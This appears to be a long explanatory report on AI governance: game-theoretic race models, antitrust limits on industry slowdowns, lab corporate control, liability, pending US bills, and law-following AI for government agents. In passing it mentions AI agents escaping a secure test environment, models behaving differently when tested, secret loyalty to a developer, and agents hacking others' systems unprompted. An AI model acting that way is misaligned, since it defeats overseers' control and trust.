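Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5. A win is worth s × e more than a loss, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s/1.5. The expected loss is 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases in which the team wins. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. In general, with n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

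If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 as before. In the example this is x/2, so weaker teams take more risk. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so the leader is secure if s is no more than Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 is secure only if its safety level is 0.2 or lower. Averaged over all possible margins, the chance of disaster is 52%.

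| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas. Each of the last three rows changes one number in the top row.*

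More teams and more enmity increase the danger in these cases, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is less likely to be weak. More surprisingly, they find that the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If that held for real companies, it would be an argument against the transparency on which most oversight depends.

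### Later models reverse the result on information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* lets chance affect the outcome too. Public information then makes rivals compete less if it shows that they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if it shows that they are close. It is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

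The 2013 model also has each team choose its safety level once, without a chance to respond to the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. If another month of work would raise a company's profits by 3% and add a 2% risk of disaster, the company would continue even if its rival had stopped. If the added risk were 4%, it would prefer to stop, provided that its rival stopped too. When each company immediately sees what the other does, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. When a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain.

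Trust matters as well as the speed of detection. If a company suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, the companies race to disaster in every equilibrium. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. They race when the risk of disaster is low and keep to a safe pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Together, the newer models support transparency about what companies are doing, although publishing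 an exact ranking of their capabilities might sometimes make a race worse.

Information can't help much if losing the race is unbearable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. It shows that self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium, and that this is easier when W is small because the loser gives up little. W plays much the same part as enmity does in the older model.

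### How many companies race, and how fast

Newer work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They find that when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger proportion goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

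The critical number also affects policy on compute. When there are few companies, giving each more resources makes AGI arrive sooner but also makes it safer, whereas with many companies it increases the risk. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated market.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of competition during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research effort, set at the level best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

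Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by 0.0025, which offsets waiting a month for the profits. A racing company would need a reduction of about 0.083, because it ignores the risk it imposes on the other two companies, which adds 0.005, and fears losing the market to them, which adds 0.075.

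The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. The figures are therefore illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to 4%, but competition for the market accounts for less than half of the difference, on average across two ways of calculating its share.

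The models differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safety can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's example, when one company nearly halts, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, better safety work would lower the risk, but the companies would offset part of that reduction by going faster.

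### The trade-off between racing and concentration

Merging AI developers into one would make them harder to check, even if fewer competitors meant a slower and safer race. A regulator that oversees several companies can compare their test results and hire people who have worked for a rival. With one developer, almost everyone who understands the system may work for it. In the inspection example, if the share of breaches that inspectors find fell from 50% to 20%, they would have to inspect every case to deter the company. Customers would also have no other supplier, and a monopoly has more money and more reason to influence the government, as Zingales argued.

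Models of the AI race mostly leave out the harms of concentrated power. Armstrong and colleagues count a working AI as a success whatever its owner does with it, and Gan omits losses to anyone outside the companies. Including those losses could change whether a race with fewer companies looks better. In Gan's main example, a race between two companies has a 53% chance of catastrophe, 22 percentage points lower than a race between three. Someone who considered permanent rule by a small group half as bad as a catastrophe would still prefer three companies if having only two raised the chance of such rule by more than 44 points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that increase. Gan's comparison also assumes that the third company's chips disappear, but if it merged with a rival, the merged company would keep them and might move faster.

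A common rule could slow several companies without merging them, and in Gan's model it reduces risk far more than removing a competitor does. But the rule would need an enforcer able to inspect every company and stop violators, which would concentrate power in the enforcer instead. Competitors who agree on a pace may also break competition law, and Fudenberg and Koh report that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

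Publishing every research finding immediately would avoid concentration altogether. In Gan's model, it slows companies to the same pace as the common rule does, because no company can get ahead and each company's research adds to a danger they all share. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) lists the choice between monopoly and competition, the sharing of research findings and the diffusion of power as separate questions for economists. The race models have made progress on the first two, but they don't measure how well anyone could restrain the winner.

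## Legal analysis of AI companies: competition, corporate control and liability

AI companies could break the law by agreeing among themselves on a common limit to the speed of development, like the one in Gan's model. Lawyers would assess this through doctrinal analysis, which means finding the rule that applies, splitting it into the points someone would have to prove, and comparing the facts with those of decided cases. The rule here is a single sentence of American competition (antitrust) law, so nearly all of the analysis depends on the cases.

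### May rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues over a slowdown must therefore prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust rule, even if other companies separately decide the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone can't support a lawsuit. But companies can form an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors, who could each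 see that the others had received the same letter, went along with the plan, and the Court treated this as a conspiracy.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved it in a less restrictive way. An agreement between AI companies to slow development looks like a limit on output, though courts hesitate to condemn unfamiliar arrangements outright. The nearest precedent is discouraging for the companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether an agreement to delay innovation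 was illegal in itself.

The companies would answer that a slowdown protects the public because competition in AI is too dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

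More limited cooperation is easier to defend. A shared test for dangerous capabilities can benefit competition by helping customers compare products, while an agreement not to release a model before June has no such benefit. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

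Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would restrict competition. Under a doctrine that dates from a 1961 railway case, the request itself doesn't violate the Sherman Act. Asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development is therefore much safer legally for companies than agreeing on a pace among themselves, even if the result is the same.

### The suit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint centres on 12 September. That day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI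 and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

The plaintiffs could compare the essay to the letter in *Interstate Circuit* (1939), since every company knew that its rivals had received the same invitation. The comparison is weaker if the replies only endorsed an idea. A chief executive who says that the industry should slow down hasn't necessarily promised to do so, whereas the distributors in that case had changed their contracts. The plaintiffs also have to prove that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worth less. The loss would be hard to measure, because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

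Even a weak claim can worry a company, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their loss. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer objects to "private self-serving agreements" over safety between powerful companies. The objection concerns oversight as well as prices, because companies that set the pace of AI development among themselves are making a public decision that no outsider can question. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The law on joint lobbying also protects such requests. Less than three months after the filing, the claims remain allegations, and class actions of this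 kind often take years.

### Who could grant a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and the essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

A waiver from the Justice Department would offer only partial protection, because the department's promise not to sue doesn't bind subscribers or state governments. Informal encouragement offers even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Full protection has to come from a statute. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and participants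 then have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Whether an agreement to slow down AI would qualify is untested.

Congress could also write a new exemption. A bipartisan bill that the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour. It targets threats such as foreign attempts to copy American models, so it wouldn't obviously cover an agreement to train more slowly.

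The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from the enforcement agencies. The panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025). Many also advise companies, which is easier when guidance is clear. When the Chamber asked about collaboration between competitors more generally, in *The Prompt*, several experts wanted the agencies to restore "safe harbors", conditions under which the agencies promise not to challenge an agreement.

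The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and collected comments on new ones in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, reported in its comment that some technology companies and former enforcers want guidance on AI in particular. But the safe harbours in the old guidelines would have been little use for a slowdown. They generally covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, or joint research that left at least three independent rivals. A slowdown works only if almost every leading developer joins, which would put it outside those limits.

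A company can learn from doctrinal analysis that sharing test results is fairly safe legally, that agreeing on release dates is risky, and that subscribers can sue even if the government won't, but the analysis can't establish whether a slowdown would prevent a disaster.

### The antimonopoly programme

Antitrust suits usually depend on proof that a company did something wrong. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for rules that would apply in advance, without such proof. They divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and propose governing it with tools that American lawmakers developed for railways, banks and telephone networks.

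One of these tools is separation, which would bar a company from owning businesses in neighbouring layers. A 1906 law stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could overcharge rival mines for transport. A similar rule for AI could stop a cloud provider from owning a model developer. An equal access rule would let the provider own a developer but require it to serve competing developers on the same terms. Courts rarely impose that duty under existing law because they generally let even a monopolist choose its customers, so Congress would have to create it. Narechania and Sitaraman also support public options, in which the government would offer services such as computing alongside private companies.

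Separation would give up the savings from integration that Korinek and Vipra describe. It could also cut developers off from their main investors, because cloud companies supplied the money or computing for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early training. Under an equal access rule, a provider couldn't easily turn away a developer with poor safety practices, and if the law let it refuse unsafe customers, it could misuse that exception against rivals. A regulator would have to settle such disputes, and the industry could try to capture that regulator too. Public computing would help universities and small companies, but a government with its own frontier models would depend less on private companies and might be harder to restrain.

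In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak argues that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient, because customers may be able to choose among many models that all run on the same cloud or chips. Marciniak considers the danger to people's rights greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get an effective review. Breaking up a company mainly addresses the difficulty of replacing the provider. The article is a narrative review of European law and cases from several countries, and it distinguishes a risk to someone's rights from a proven violation. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities, so a customer who loses access to an AI service can't normally sue the company under the Charter itself.

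A government needs to know how cloud companies and AI developers are connected before it can separate them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, used its power to demand documents from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the staff report published in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received rights to a share of revenue or profits and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the money on their partners' cloud services.

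FTC staff warned that some terms in contracts between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make switching providers expensive, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with. The staff didn't conclude that any partnership was illegal. Their report is strong evidence of what the contracts contained, because the companies had to hand over the contracts, but it soon became dated. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power.

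### Who controls an AI company from the inside

Competition law limits what a company can do to its rivals and customers, while corporate law determines who can overrule its managers. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Several AI companies have added a body that is supposed to put a public mission before profit.

A nonprofit parent has the strongest legal position. Its directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and it can replace a company's board if it owns enough of the voting shares. The state attorney general can sue if the directors misuse charitable assets, but members of the public generally can't.

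A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, only shareholders can sue over this balance, and in an unlisted company those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough. Courts also accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably approve. The law therefore allows directors to put safety before profit but does little to make them do so.

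Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares designed to let them elect a majority of the board. The trustees don't run the company and can't order it to withdraw a model, but the directors they elect could dismiss a chief executive who refused to withdraw one. Anthropic has said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust can withstand an ordinary disagreement with investors but perhaps not sustained opposition from nearly all of them.

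OpenAI's restructuring shows how a state can use corporate law for oversight. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. To restructure so that it could raise more money, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets, not to object. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft held about 27%.

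The attorneys general attached conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can require precautions or halt a release, even one allowed under the company's own risk thresholds. The company must tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

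These conditions give the committee real authority over the company, which few outsiders have, but its members belong to the same organisation. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have been supervising themselves. The conditions gave the foundation a year, until October 2026, to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. If the committee never uses its powers, only the attorneys general are in a good position to complain, and they have many other duties.

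OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board exercised its legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days.

Events in 2026 have tested the arrangement further. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, unless the committee or the government stops it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could tell a board about problems that managers would rather hide, but the board would still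 have to act on them.

### Liability as oversight after the fact

If directors fail to prevent harm, the victims may be able to sue. Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when only the developer knows what precautions were possible. Under strict liability, the victim needs to prove only that the system caused the harm.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil recommends strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. The amount would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

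Suppose that releasing a model creates a 10% chance of an accident costing $50 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, and the company would pay almost none of it. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the company would expect to pay 10% of that, or $100 million. It would then have a reason to account for the catastrophe's expected cost when deciding whether to release the model, even without a regulator's approval process.

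American constitutional law is an obstacle to such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is twenty times the compensation. The Court has also held that a jury can't punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and most of the potential victims in Weil's proposal are outside it. Weil would have to persuade courts to treat risk differently from past harm, or find another way to charge companies for it, such as compulsory insurance. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. The method also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

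*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats liability as a supplement to regulation. Similarly, in the economic model of Guerreiro and colleagues, liability worked best when combined with mandatory tests.

Liability is a poor remedy for concentrated power in particular, because a plaintiff normally has to show an injury to person, property or finances. A voter whose AI adviser favoured its maker's interests, or a citizen whose government no longer needs to respond to the public, has probably suffered no such injury.

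### Three bills before Congress

Congress could settle several of these questions by statute. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By early December, members had put forward three detailed proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

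| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop one | What developers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold approval | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release or issue an emergency order | Government safety standards |

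*Based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.*

Who should inspect AI models depends partly on who has the expertise. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, favours licensed private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet, and a market for testing would attract money and talent to develop them. Small testing groups now depend on whatever access the companies give them. Government evaluators wouldn't need the companies' goodwill, but the government would have to recruit people the companies can pay far more. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could examine a model before the company used it, even internally. This matters for concentrated power because a company could gain a large advantage from a model it never released.

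Private verifiers also need someone to pay them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped for another contract could still be reluctant to fail its client. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks for mandatory, independent audits.

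The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so a single violation that lasted a year could cost a developer up to $365 million. That is more than the $200 million gain in the earlier inspection example, but the developer would pay only if someone discovered the violation. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers on its own. The bill wouldn't cover a model that helped its owner seize power, because the owner would have intended those actions.

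Rules for blocking models can have a similar gap. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A model with a secret loyalty to its developer wouldn't meet that test, because it would remain under the developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

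Broader powers carry the opposite risk. The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into a licensing law, and an official who must approve every release could delay a company for political reasons or favour a friendly one. The company could challenge a refusal in court, as Anthropic has challenged the Pentagon, but could lose its lead while it waited. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the regulator require limits on how fast a company's capabilities grow. A limit imposed by law would also avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't be agreeing on it among themselves. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process along with strong oversight. How much that protects a company will depend on how quickly judges can review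 an order and how much they defer to the government's technical experts.

State law would provide another check on the federal regulator. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier federal draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. If states keep their powers, a company that wins over the Commerce Department still has to comply with California's laws, though it may also face conflicting rules.

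None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

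## Legal analysis of governments that use AI

The three bills would give American officials new powers over AI companies. Constitutional and administrative law limits how officials may use their powers. Those limits work partly because a government needs thousands of people to carry out its decisions, some of whom may refuse.

### Refusal by officials

A president who wants a critic audited or a rival arrested needs the help of tax inspectors, police officers and prosecutors, and the law gives them reasons to refuse. American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, but the presumption doesn't protect a soldier who obeys a plainly criminal one. Federal agencies may not punish civil servants for refusing an order that would require them to break the law.

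*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The Supreme Court's ruling gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The commandos have no such immunity, so they would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. A president could promise to pardon them for federal crimes, but they would have to trust that promise. AI agents given the same order could not be imprisoned for obeying it.

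Under German law, an official who doubts that an instruction is lawful must tell a superior and, if the superior insists, the next superior up. If that person confirms the instruction, the official has to carry it out, unless it would clearly be an offence or violate human dignity. Even when the official obeys, at least two other people have had to take responsibility for the order.

Replacing officials with software also removes the variety among them. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model with the same 5% chance of refusing do the work instead, and all respond alike, the chance is 95%. The example overstates how likely human officials are to block the order, because they influence one another and have often obeyed illegal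 orders together. But if a model reliably refused such orders, every copy would refuse.

### Rules that still apply

Constitutional limits on a government still apply when it automates its work. If an AI agent hacks into someone's phone for the police, the government has carried out a search and normally needs a warrant. Courts have also applied these limits to simpler software. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho found that the state had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set budgets for disabled people's care.

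Other rules are harder to apply to governments that use AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American doctrines on due process, equal protection and the delegation of power presuppose human decision-makers. For instance, someone who claims that the government discriminated by race usually has to prove that it meant to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the tax authority that audit political opponents without leaving any record of a decision to target them. The victims might be unable to prove a motive, and officials and agencies are often immune from claims for damages.

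Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets a computer make a decision alone only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A computer can register a car, for example, but can't decide whether to ban a demonstration. An agency could get around such a rule by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The European Union's highest court partly closed this loophole in a 2023 case about the credit agency Schufa, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But that case concerned data protection law, which doesn't cover national security, and the EU's AI Act also exempts military, defence and national security systems.

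### "Law-Following AI"

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, proposes building AI agents that would serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when that suited their users. A henchman might obey minor laws to avoid attention, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It would be safer for its user than a human accomplice, because it wouldn't testify in return for a lighter sentence and its user could erase its memory.

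Suppose the White House sends a tax agency's AI agent a list of the president's critics and tells it to audit them. A law-following agent would search for applicable rules and find a federal statute that forbids the president to request audits of particular taxpayers. It would then judge how likely the audits were to break that statute. It could go ahead if the risk was small, ask a human lawyer if the answer was unclear, or refuse. The article gives priority to central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and doesn't expect agents to follow every law perfectly. It considers the case for law-following agents strongest where they exercise government power.

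An AI agent can't currently break the law in the strict sense, because only persons have legal duties. The article would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax. So a duty doesn't require personhood, but people still file the estate's tax return, whereas an AI agent would have to comply by itself.

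A harder problem is whose reading of the law an AI agent should follow. A February 2025 executive order makes the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved the CIA's use of waterboarding, and an agent that treated such advice as final would have gone ahead with it. If the agent relied on its own reading, the company that trained it would in effect be interpreting the law for the government. Following the courts is the most defensible answer, but courts usually rule after the government has acted, and many secret programmes never reach them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could impose a reading on the executive branch's agents without intruding on the president's own authority to interpret the law, but they leave the question open and worry about the current Supreme Court's sympathy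 for executive power.

Law can also be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many Northerners refused on moral grounds. An AI agent that followed only the law would have helped to catch them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that agents need some ethical limits beyond the law, but they prefer to rely mainly on rules made by a democratic legislature, which they consider more legitimate than a company's own moral rules. That argument no longer holds once a ruler controls the legislature. In March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws, and an agent that followed the law would have followed the new ones. The proposal therefore protects better against a leader who breaks the law than against one who changes it first.

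A leader could also divide an illegal plan into lawful steps. One agent could collect a candidate's travel schedule, another could look for weaknesses in the software of a campaign bus, and neither would know about the planned assassination. Someone would also have to check that agents reliably refuse illegal orders, which is difficult because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

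### AI that writes and enforces the law

Law-following agents might eventually follow laws that AI systems wrote. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to be subject to the law in practice, to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and to draft, interpret and enforce rules. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre already passed an ordinance on water meters written by ChatGPT in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for national legislation.

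Because only a few models are good enough for this work, the same one might draft a statute, advise the judge who interprets it and select the people to investigate under it. An error or bias in that model would then affect every stage, and formally separate branches of government would no longer check one another. Agents might also influence the rules that govern them. Kolt's example is the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude, using first drafts from several Claude models. The constitution is a company document, not a law, but a ministry that asked an AI system to draft AI regulation would be doing something similar.

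Kolt also warns about "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest offence. Legislatures set many penalties assuming that most offenders will not be caught. If the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one driver in a hundred, a driver who speeds on 250 days a year can expect to pay $500. If cameras and AI agents caught every offence, the same driver would owe $50,000 under the same law.

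Perfect enforcement by AI could also prevent legal change. Texas rarely enforced its ban on gay sex, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003 after two men who had been arrested challenged it. If the state had detected every violation, it could have convicted thousands of people before any court heard the challenge. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible and let the state punish reformers before they could argue their case.

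Strict enforcement can also have the opposite effect. If all voters received speeding fines, they would soon demand a higher limit, and a system that caught everyone would also catch powerful offenders. The greater danger is probably perfect detection combined with selective punishment. A government that knew about everyone's offences could prosecute only its critics, and each case would be legally sound. Kolt notes that companies could also tell the AI agents they supply to ignore offences that serve their business interests.

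### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over who sets the limits on a government's AI went to court. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

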